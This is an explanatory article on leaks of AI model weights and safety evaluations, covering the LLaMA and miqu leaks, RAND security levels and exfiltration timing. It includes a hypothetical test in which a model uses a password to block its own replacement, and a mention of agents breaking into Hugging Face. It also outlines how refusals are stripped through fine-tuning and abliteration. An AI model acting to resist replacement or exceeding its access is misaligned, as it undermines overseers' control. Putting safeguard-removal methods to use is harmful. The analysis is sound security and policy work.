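# Leaks of frontier AI model weights and internal safety evaluations

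## What can leak from an AI developer and what each kind of material allows

A leak from an AI developer occurs when internal material reaches people the developer did not authorise to have it. An employee may hand it over, a badly configured server may expose it, or an intruder may copy it. Since 2023, several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have had leaks, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The leaked material ranged from a complete trained model to draft blog posts. The consequences varied just as widely, because people can use a copied model to do work but can only get information from a copied document.

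### Weights, and why one file is worth so much

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, many billions of them, until the model's output is good. Nearly all of the developer's spending goes into producing them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a news report that relays the Financial Times, puts the investment behind today's most powerful models in the billions.

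Rebuilding a frontier model requires chips, data and training methods. According to RAND, someone who already has the weights file needs only the computing power to run it and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training starts. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words of text). Keeping the architecture secret offers little protection, since an engineer can memorize it and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, estimated that he spends almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file".

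The price per word is low, but the entry cost is large. The biggest models take up terabytes, and a model with 2.8 trillion parameters will not run on a home computer. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, treats this as a logistical problem rather than real protection. That seems right, because one operator with a data centre in a permissive country could run the model and sell accounts to everyone else.

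Most of the leading American models are closed. The developer keeps the weights and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service, so the developer can see who is asking for what, ban accounts, or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download, and nobody can recall it afterwards. (Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an open-source release should also contain enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify the system.) If a closed model's weights leak, it becomes an open-weight model for whoever has the copy. Research on open-weight models is therefore the best available evidence of what a thief could do.

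Some of a closed model's protections, such as filters and monitoring, run on the developer's servers, so a thief who takes the weights doesn't get them. The developer trained the habit of refusing dangerous requests into the weights, so it comes with them. Removing it takes fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports an argument by Jain and colleagues that safety training often acts as a wrapper, which suppresses what the model can do without deleting it. If so, an attacker doesn't need to teach the model chemistry or hacking, because a few examples of compliance are enough to give access to knowledge it already has.

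Removing a model's safety training can take little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects early results, including one in which Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples and another in which Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 on computing to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Both experiments used models that are now old. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written summary of an independent evaluation, reports that reducing refusals from 100% to 5% in Kimi K2.5, a much stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost under $500 and took about ten hours of work. The summary is a weak source, but its figure is consistent with the earlier ones.

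"Abliteration", an alternative to fine-tuning that needs no training data, removes a model's capacity to refuse by editing its weights directly. This sometimes worsens the model's performance. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated".

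The survey includes one exception. A group built safety into the first stage of training, when developers can filter dangerous material out of the data, and found that its models still resisted after 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards are therefore not always easy to remove. But those models had 6.9 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth of the 2.8 trillion mentioned above. The method also takes a lot of computing power, and a developer has to have used it before the weights leak.

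### How a safety evaluation gets its numbers

A leaked test result needs much more interpretation than a leaked model. A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things a model can do, or how it behaves when it has the chance to misbehave. Red-teaming is a looser practice in which people try to make a system fail so that the developer can fix the failures. Developers publish their own test results for a model in a document called a system card.

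In July 2026, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's successor to the model above. One task in UK AISI / CAISI (2026) was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 made ten attempts, or runs. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one run, a success rate of 10%. Both "more than halfway" and "one in ten" describe this result correctly, but they give rather different impressions. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the versions on sale have them on. The network also had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate way in.

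Ten runs are very few for a measurement as noisy as an evaluation. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. For a pass-or-fail test, the standard error, the usual measure of this noise, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of independent runs. A rate of 10% has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points over 10 runs and just under 1 point over 1,000. If the 1,000 runs repeat a handful of similar tasks, they are not independent, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that correcting for such clusters can make the standard error more than three times as large. It recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside every score.

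The measured result also depends on how a request is worded and how many times an attacker tries. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that, across 27 models, compliance with requests for help with terrorism rose from 17% to 42% when testers kept the technical content but changed the stated purpose from openly harmful to research. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, so the same safeguard could appear as 93% effective in a document that measures single attempts and about 50% effective in one that measures sets of ten.

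People can read the same leaked number in very different ways, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model in a scenario that its staff wrote to provoke misbehavior. The model is working as an office assistant when it comes across an email announcing that a newer system will replace it that evening. It has a password that it could use to block the change. The staff turn off all monitoring and run the scenario 1,000 times, and the model uses the password in 100 of those runs. A slide reporting a "10% failure rate" then leaks.

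The one-in-ten rate applies only to situations like the one in the test, but many readers will take it to mean that the product misbehaves one time in ten. If it did, a million working sessions a day would produce 100,000 incidents a day. Suppose instead that such a situation comes up in one session out of 100,000, and that the monitoring on the finished product stops 95% of attempts. A million sessions would then contain ten such situations and one attempt with a 5% chance of success, which works out to about one incident every twenty days. The first estimate is two million times the second. The slide doesn't show how often the situation comes up or how many attempts the monitoring stops, so the developer would have to supply those figures, and outsiders would have good reason to want them checked.

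For anyone who holds stolen weights, though, the raw 10% is more accurate and may even be too low, because they run the model without the monitoring and can set up the provoking situation as often as they like.

### What each kind of material gives to whom

| Material | A criminal | A rival developer | A state | The public | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model with no filters, logs or account bans, given the machines to run it | A finished product and clues to how its maker built it | The same, for secret use on its own machines | Use and outside study, if the file circulates | No |
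| Access to a model | Its abilities, until someone notices | Answers to study or to train a smaller model on | A preview of its abilities, and some use of them | Very little | Yes, apart from answers already saved |
| Source code | Flaws to exploit | Methods | Methods, if it has chips and engineers | Some insight into how a product works | No, though its value fades |
| Evaluation results | Hints about which safeguards fail | A measure of its own lag or lead | Warning of what others may soon be able to do | Evidence about risk | No, but the developer of a closed model can repair the flaw |
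| Plans and messages | Names and system details that help with a break-in | Launch dates, prices, research ideas | A picture of who works on what | The company's private view of its own product | No, but plans can change |

Weights and source code are useful to different thieves. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe that a weight file gives its holder a working capability at once, without further research. Know-how gives an advantage that carries over from one generation of models to the next, but only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal gang could do little with such a secret except sell it. Their example of know-how is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots pleasant to use. A spy who had obtained it before publication would not have gained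 a model, but would have been able to improve every model trained afterwards.

Know-how also ages. According to the same study, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which indicates both how valuable such secrets are and how soon newer ones overtake them. The same training recipe can be in code, a document, a message thread and the heads of the people who wrote it, so a leak of staff messages can also expose research. Participants in the study's workshop thought that some of the most valuable ideas could escape through an overheard phone call.

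Access is the only item on the list that a developer can revoke. In spring 2026 a small group gained unauthorized access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they kept to harmless jobs such as building websites so that Anthropic would not notice and lock them out. People with a copied file don't need to be that careful, because the developer can't take it back. The group had found the model partly by guessing its address from naming habits exposed in an earlier breach at another company, so even mundane leaked material can lead to a more serious breach.

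A government can press a company to withdraw a closed model, but once copies of leaked weights are circulating, no company can withdraw them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) warns that leaked or stolen weights may significantly undermine a government's ability to respond to an emergency. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly, including Meta's LLaMA.

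Freely available model weights can help defenders. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for its investigation because the guardrails on closed models wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. A company's lawyers would probably object to using stolen weights this way, so the benefit comes mostly from weights that a developer published on purpose.

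Of these materials, evaluation results may be the most useful to the public. *Guardrails Under Test* objects that developers measure safety in private, against their own standards, with no obligation to publish the results. Where that is true, a leak can be the only way for outsiders to learn of a bad result. It can also show a criminal which pretext gets a model to comply, at least until the developer fixes the weakness.

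### The routes by which material gets out

The same document can reach the public in several ways, and the route affects who selected it, whether readers can check it and how much warning the developer had.

An insider who leaks deliberately knows which material matters and selects it, usually for their own reasons. Many insiders leak without meaning to. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human routes, including careless conversation, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. When material leaks through an error, nobody selects what gets out. In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's publishing software left nearly 3,000 files open to anyone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), and reporters decided which of them were news. In a break-in, the intruder chooses what to take and may keep it secret, sell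 it or publish it. Security specialists call the copying exfiltration, and the developer may learn of it late or never.

A source-based report relies on unnamed people and publishes no underlying document, so readers have to trust the outlet and its sources' memory or summary of a test whose set-up they cannot see. When a court order makes documents public, readers can read them directly, but the opposing side has usually selected them to win a case, and the developer has had time to prepare its answer.

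A developer that publishes its own material, for instance in a system card, controls what it releases, when, and in what words. Neither voluntary publication nor disclosure under a court order is a leak, but both help to separate the effects of leaking from the effects of the material. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 online on 27 July 2026, and from that day anyone with enough computers had the same access to the model that a thief would have to a closed one. Unlike a developer whose weights are stolen, Moonshot could have tested beforehand how easily others could remove the model's refusals. *Guardrails Under Test* found no major laboratory publishing open weights that had answered that question.

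## The LLaMA weights on 4chan in 2023 and later leaks of weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta granted access case by case under a noncommercial license. According to The New York Times (2023), the company released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. Approved researchers could download a full copy, so Meta relied on thousands of people outside the company not to share the weights.

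That control lasted about a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also share pieces of the file with others, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked copy with the official weights and found that they matched. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone filed a request on Meta's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, asking the company to add the torrent link. Meta would not say where the leak came from, but said that some people had tried to get around its approval process.

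Meta tried to remove the copies but stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers, which had probably led to the leak. Fortune (2023) reports that the company had no plans to give up open research. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes a takedown request to GitHub in which Meta called one user's copy an unauthorized distribution, and the user's page went offline. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned people not to upload the weights. Takedown requests work on companies that answer legal letters, but they did little about the torrents. In June, two US senators still described the model as available to anyone, anywhere in the world.

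The file was less useful to most people than this suggests. LLaMA was a raw model, trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation, and running it took some experience with servers. Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the hardware for the largest version. The 13-billion-parameter version was much more accessible because it ran on a single A100, a data-center chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. Meta claimed that this version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on many tests.

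### What the leak added to authorized access

Ten days after the torrent appeared, a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a chatbot made from the smallest LLaMA model for under $600. The group seems to have got the weights from Meta, though people often credit Alpaca to the leak because of the dates. VentureBeat states that Meta had given Stanford the weights for the project through its case-by-case scheme, and that the leak came afterward. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), the group's own announcement, doesn't explain how they got the weights, but their conduct suggests that they had a license. They banned commercial use because LLaMA's license did, and they asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights of their own.

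Alpaca's developers turned the raw LLaMA model into a passable assistant for less than $600. They started with 175 human-written instructions and answers and used one of OpenAI's models to produce 52,000 more in the same style, which cost less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight rented A100 chips, for less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's answer 89 times, but the test was small and the judges had built Alpaca themselves.

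Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the researchers, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model remained the key bottleneck. Stanford had published Alpaca's code and training data but held back the weights. By early April, more than 2,400 people had copied the code, and a Stanford graduate, Eric Wang, had released a version called Alpaca-LoRA. According to its project page, it could run on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer that cost $55. Alpaca-LoRA was an add-on that needed LLaMA's weights to work, and people whom Meta had not approved could get those weights from the torrent.

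Alpaca would therefore have existed without the leak, but it would have spread more slowly among people outside Meta's list. Stanford closed its public demo on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but kept the code public.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023. Their letter put the word "leak" in quotation marks (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, because it had done so little to prevent this, and that it appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk beforehand.

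The senators acknowledged that open access lets a larger community find and fix weaknesses, and that keeping AI in a few companies could stifle competition. But they objected that developers can update a centralized model when people abuse it and can't update copies that are already out. As an example of the difference in safeguards, they noted that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. This was to be expected from a raw model. Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse requests, so nobody had to remove its refusals.

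The senators documented only minor misuse. They cited people who used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there, as well as errors and troubling answers from the Alpaca demo, which was built with authorized access to LLaMA. Their nine questions were better than their evidence. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to track the copies, and whether it had considered letting researchers use LLaMA on its own servers. They wanted answers by 15 June.

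Meta does not appear to have published a written reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but at a company-wide meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a threat to open-source developers because it carried an implied "or else" without proposing any rule. Even so, VentureBeat soon reported that Meta planned to make LLaMA available for commercial use, and in July the company published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for businesses as well as researchers.

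### Mistral and the "miqu" model

The next well-known leaked model was also built on Llama 2. On about 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. The name suggested "Mistral quantized". Mistral is a French AI company, and quantizing a model means storing its weights as less precise numbers so it can run on cheaper machines. The Decoder reports that in most early tests by users, the model equaled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best model with published weights. On one test, only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better.

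Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak. According to VentureBeat, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said the file was a copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by training Llama 2 further, and that it was watermarked with a hidden mark that helps the owner recognize a copy. He left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider crediting Mistral, rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove the files.

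Both leaks began outside the company, with someone who had received a copy or bypassed the checks on who could get one. Meta and Mistral reacted differently because they had different things to lose. Mistral already had better models, and Mensch used the announcement to hint at them, so the leak became publicity for the company. A developer whose newest and best model had leaked would probably be less cheerful. Mistral would still have struggled to remove the file, because another user soon posted an unquantized version and takedown requests would have met the same difficulty as Meta's.

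Miqu also gives a rough measure of how fast freely available models were catching up. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and about ten months later anyone with the hardware could download a model that approached it on at least one test, EQ-Bench, which measures how well a model judges people's emotions. One test is weak evidence of overall ability, though, and users tend to share the good results.

### The predicted harms and the evidence since

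When LLaMA leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect a flood of personalized spam and phishing. According to CyberScoop, the model could easily produce spam and disinformation, and with further fine-tuning it could produce malware or instructions for explosives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued more generally that nobody knew everything these models could do. In his view, each additional model in circulation gave someone another chance to discover a dangerous ability that its developer had missed, by which time it would be too late to withdraw the file.

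Others doubted that much harm would follow. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out in 2023 that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but there didn't seem to be any documented cases. (They did not count students cheating or websites filling up with AI text, since the people involved did not intend harm.) Vipul Ved Prakash had helped create a widely used anti-spam system, and his company, Together, was building open models. He told VentureBeat that spammers would not bother with LLaMA because they had far cheaper ways to write spam.

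More than three years later, nobody seems to have published a study that traces a fraud campaign or a piece of malware to the leaked LLaMA files. This supports the skeptics somewhat, but less than it appears to, because hardly anyone was in a position to find such a case. A model on a private computer sends no logs to its developer, and a scam email doesn't show which model wrote it. Claude, by contrast, is a closed model that runs on a system Anthropic oversees. CBS News notes that this is partly why Anthropic could reveal in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development. Misuse of closed models therefore becomes public much more often than misuse of open ones, so a count of known cases would make open models look safer than they are.

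There is better evidence for images. Blumenthal and Hawley had pointed to Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator that people used to make pornographic fakes of real women. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the European nonprofit AI Forensics measured the demand for such pictures in 2026 by putting an image-editing tool on Hugging Face that recorded requests without producing pictures. The group did not label the tool as suitable for sexual material. Within a week the tool received 1,081 requests, of which 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests, or more than fifty, targeted a minor. The group also tested nine of the most popular real tools with an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven undressed her on request.

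Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found one user offering more than a dozen add-ons for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics. The add-ons are LoRA files, the same cheap kind that Wang used to turn LLaMA into a chatbot.

This is serious harm from freely available models, and it confirms part of what the senators feared. It is little evidence about leaks, though, because people put these tools on Hugging Face deliberately. Some of the harm also depends on the host. The tools that AI Forensics tested run on Hugging Face's own cloud service, where their output can be filtered, but only 3% of the tools it audited had a filter.

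Even with perfect records of misuse, the effect of the LLaMA leak would be hard to separate from that of Llama 2. From July 2023 anyone could legally download Llama 2, a newer model from the same company, so a spammer that autumn had no reason to look for the LLaMA torrent. The leak could have had a separate effect for about four and a half months before then. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, thought it made little difference even in that period. He told VentureBeat in June that a research institute backed by the UAE government had already released a better 40-billion-parameter model, and that such models would have spread at much the same pace without LLaMA. However, he was describing the situation three months after the leak, and LLaMA was the most powerful model the public could download when it first appeared on 4chan.

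If the leak helped persuade Meta to release Llama 2 openly, then some of what people built on Llama 2, good and bad, is also a consequence of the leak, including miqu. In spring 2023, Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that many people would have liked LLaMA to be completely open, but that she didn't think this was "the responsible thing to do today". A few months later, Meta made Llama 2 more or less completely open. Fortune (2024), describing the argument inside Meta that summer over whether to release Llama 2, notes that the first model had caught on with developers after it leaked.

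But Meta had other reasons. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was arguing in May that the open platform would win, and a company that trails its rivals can gain by giving away what they sell. The leak had shown Meta that developers wanted the model, and no visible disaster had followed. This probably helped people inside the company who were already arguing for openness.

### Models without safeguards in 2026

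Unlike LLaMA, today's open-weight models have refusals, and removing them has become routine. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. "Heretic" is the name of a free tool for removing them. The count covers files, not users, and one popular model can account for many of the files, so it is better evidence of how easy the modification is than of how much harm results.

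Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access to systems or to generate malicious code. A model that answers every question is not necessarily designed for hacking, so the company has to decide which of these models break its rule. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, that the uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. The same uploader still offered another version, which they said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left up others advertised for the same purpose.

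Uploaders' claims are promotional, but test results are also available. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 could write a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Browser makers have usually fixed a flaw by the time it is widely known, so the danger is mostly to people who haven't installed the update. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once the testers had removed its safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models and so has an interest in results like these.

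None of this required a leak, because Z.ai had published the weights. The effect of a future leak therefore depends heavily on how far published models lag behind closed ones. In 2023 Manning could defend the release of LLaMA partly because it was smaller and less capable than the best closed models. That defense is harder to make now. According to CBS News, Moonshot concedes that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall but claims that it beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. UK and US government testers found that Kimi K3 was clearly behind in hacking ability, so the lag evidently depends on the task.

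The sooner published models catch up with a closed model, the less a thief gains by stealing its weights. Suppose that published models match a closed model's hacking ability nine months after its launch. Someone who copies the weights on launch day has a nine-month head start over everyone who waits for the free equivalent, while someone who copies them six months later has only three months. A thief could still do a lot of damage in that time, because the developer may be using it to let software companies find and repair their flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. If the companies that now publish their best models stopped doing so, the head start would grow.

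### Who gains when weights get out

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but that this is quite different from giving everyone the finished product. According to 何's (2026) Taiwanese summary of the article, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, Woodward also considers unrestricted models effective tools for security professionals who investigate flaws. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, maintains that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies technology ethics, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risk.

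The work of the AI researcher Andrew Arditi supports both positions. In 2024 he and his colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request, which they could study only because they had access to those internals. The finding helps explain why safety training is so fragile, which developers need to know to improve it. It also became part of the scientific basis for abliteration. Arditi is torn, and would like ways of customizing models that do not remove every safeguard.

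In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a joint letter that open weights strengthen defense, because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which has bought Hugging Face, sells chips to people who run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to its closed models.

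The case for a leak is weaker than the case for publication, because a leak comes without permission. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI that favored openness, noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright. Its example was Stanford, which held back Alpaca's weights while it waited for Meta's guidance. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", because it was still relatively closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

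Hobbyists and independent researchers had fewer scruples than Stanford and benefited from the leak. Shawn Presser, a researcher who helped distribute the weights, expected it to be a huge milestone because the 13-billion-parameter version needed only one chip, which so many people could get. Di Ferrante thought open systems were good on balance because they prevented a monopoly by OpenAI and a few others.

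Biderman told The Verge she worried that if people ignore the terms on which a company shares its work, companies will find it harder to share anything. Some Google staff reacted this way two months later, when CNBC reported how much text the company had used to train its PaLM 2 model. One Google researcher complained that such leaks erode trust and lead to less openness over time. But the NZ Herald reported that Google and OpenAI were already becoming more secretive before that. Meta responded to the leak of its own weights by releasing its next set of weights for free.

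## Could the weights of today's closed models be stolen?

Meta and Mistral lost control of weights that they had given to outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic do not share the weights of their best models this way, so a thief would have to break in or get help from an insider. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that a capable government could probably steal the weights. According to its sources, security assessments had put both companies at or slightly below the third level of a five-level scale from RAND. A company at that level should be able to stop criminals, but not foreign intelligence services.

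### RAND's five security levels

RAND drew up the scale for its 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It defines each level by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop, and lists the minimum measures needed to reach that level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
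|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Ordinary commercial security products, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
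| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of the weights while they are in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, but differ in how much priority the state gives the theft. The most capable countries can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. RAND cautiously defined SL5 as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these top-priority operations, and in 2024 it considered that level impossible to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements, followed in 2026.

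The levels are cumulative, so a company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. Excellent software security doesn't help if someone has left a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine. A few strong measures are therefore not enough to raise a company's level. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, by July 2025 OpenAI was keeping internal systems offline unless they had explicit approval to connect, had introduced biometric access controls, and was restricting employees to projects they had clearance for. The sources still put OpenAI at around SL3 more than a year later, even though some of these measures sound like the upper end of RAND's scale.

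RAND did not intend the levels as a compliance standard. Its experts disagreed more about the higher levels: some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

The study's probabilities are also easy to misread. In its press release, RAND (2024) gave the example that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance. These estimates assume an average technology company with basic security, and they count an attack as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if nothing is stolen, so the 80% figure is not a top state's chance of stealing Claude.

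### The December ratings and their sources

The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the ratings. The Reuters account, published in Daily Sabah as *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, doesn't identify the assessors, the date of the assessments or the measures the companies lacked. "At or just below" SL3 could mean that one company met the level and the other didn't, or that both met most of the requirements.

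Brianna Rosen, who spoke on the record, was less ambiguous. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that she said the two companies were "not even fully" at SL3, and that this was well below what they would need against a state such as China. Rosen is a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, and World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* says she is now research director of an AI policy think tank. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She knows the scale well because RAND consulted her as an expert for its 2024 study.

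In the replies that ProtoThema reports, neither company disputed the ratings. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

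According to Free Press Journal (2026), Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers with advanced techniques. It added that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level. RAND expects an SL3 system to cope with disgruntled employees, so if Anthropic can't be confident of stopping a sophisticated insider, "slightly below SL3" sounds about right. In that case, the reassurance in several news reports that both companies can keep out criminals is a little too generous, since SL3 is also the level meant to stop criminal syndicates.

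The August report was 186 pages long, and the headlines were about parts other than the weak security, as in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. The weak security became the headline in December because of a one-line rating from two anonymous people.

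### Did publishing the ratings help attackers?

The rating probably helped attackers very little. An intelligence service that wanted the weights would have probed the defenses itself, and the rating doesn't show where the gaps are. The general level of security wasn't much of a secret either. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed from outside that most leading labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. A leaked list of the missing measures would have been much more dangerous, because attackers could have used it immediately, while some of the repairs would take years.

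It is harder to tell whether publication forces companies to fix their security. The day after the Financial Times report, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had tightened security around their most capable models. But they linked the change to their work on cryptography and didn't say when they had made it, so it may well have come before the report.

Arnold (2025) points out in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that expensive measures such as secure data centers and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting employees' access, all of which would slow work on the models. RAND's experts disagreed about the same trade-off in 2024. Some insisted that a company must reduce the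 number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

Publicity creates political pressure, and both named experts used it. Neuberger wanted requirements, while Rosen wanted the government to share its expertise and classified threat assessments with the companies. Publicity could also backfire, because a company that sees assessors' findings in newspapers has a reason to ask for vaguer assessments next time or show them to fewer people.

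### How long it takes to copy a trillion parameters

Weights are harder to steal than most secrets because the file is so big. Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, or 8 bits. (Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter and then run them with fewer.) The file is 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit a second takes about 2.3 hours. If the developer caps all outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte a second, copying it takes about 12 days.

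A theft that takes longer gives the developer more chances to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that defenders have a fixed probability p of detecting the thief each day, so the thief's chance of remaining undetected for T days is (1 − p)^T. If p is 5%, a thief who needs 2.3 hours succeeds more than 99% of the time, and one who needs 12 days succeeds about 54% of the time.

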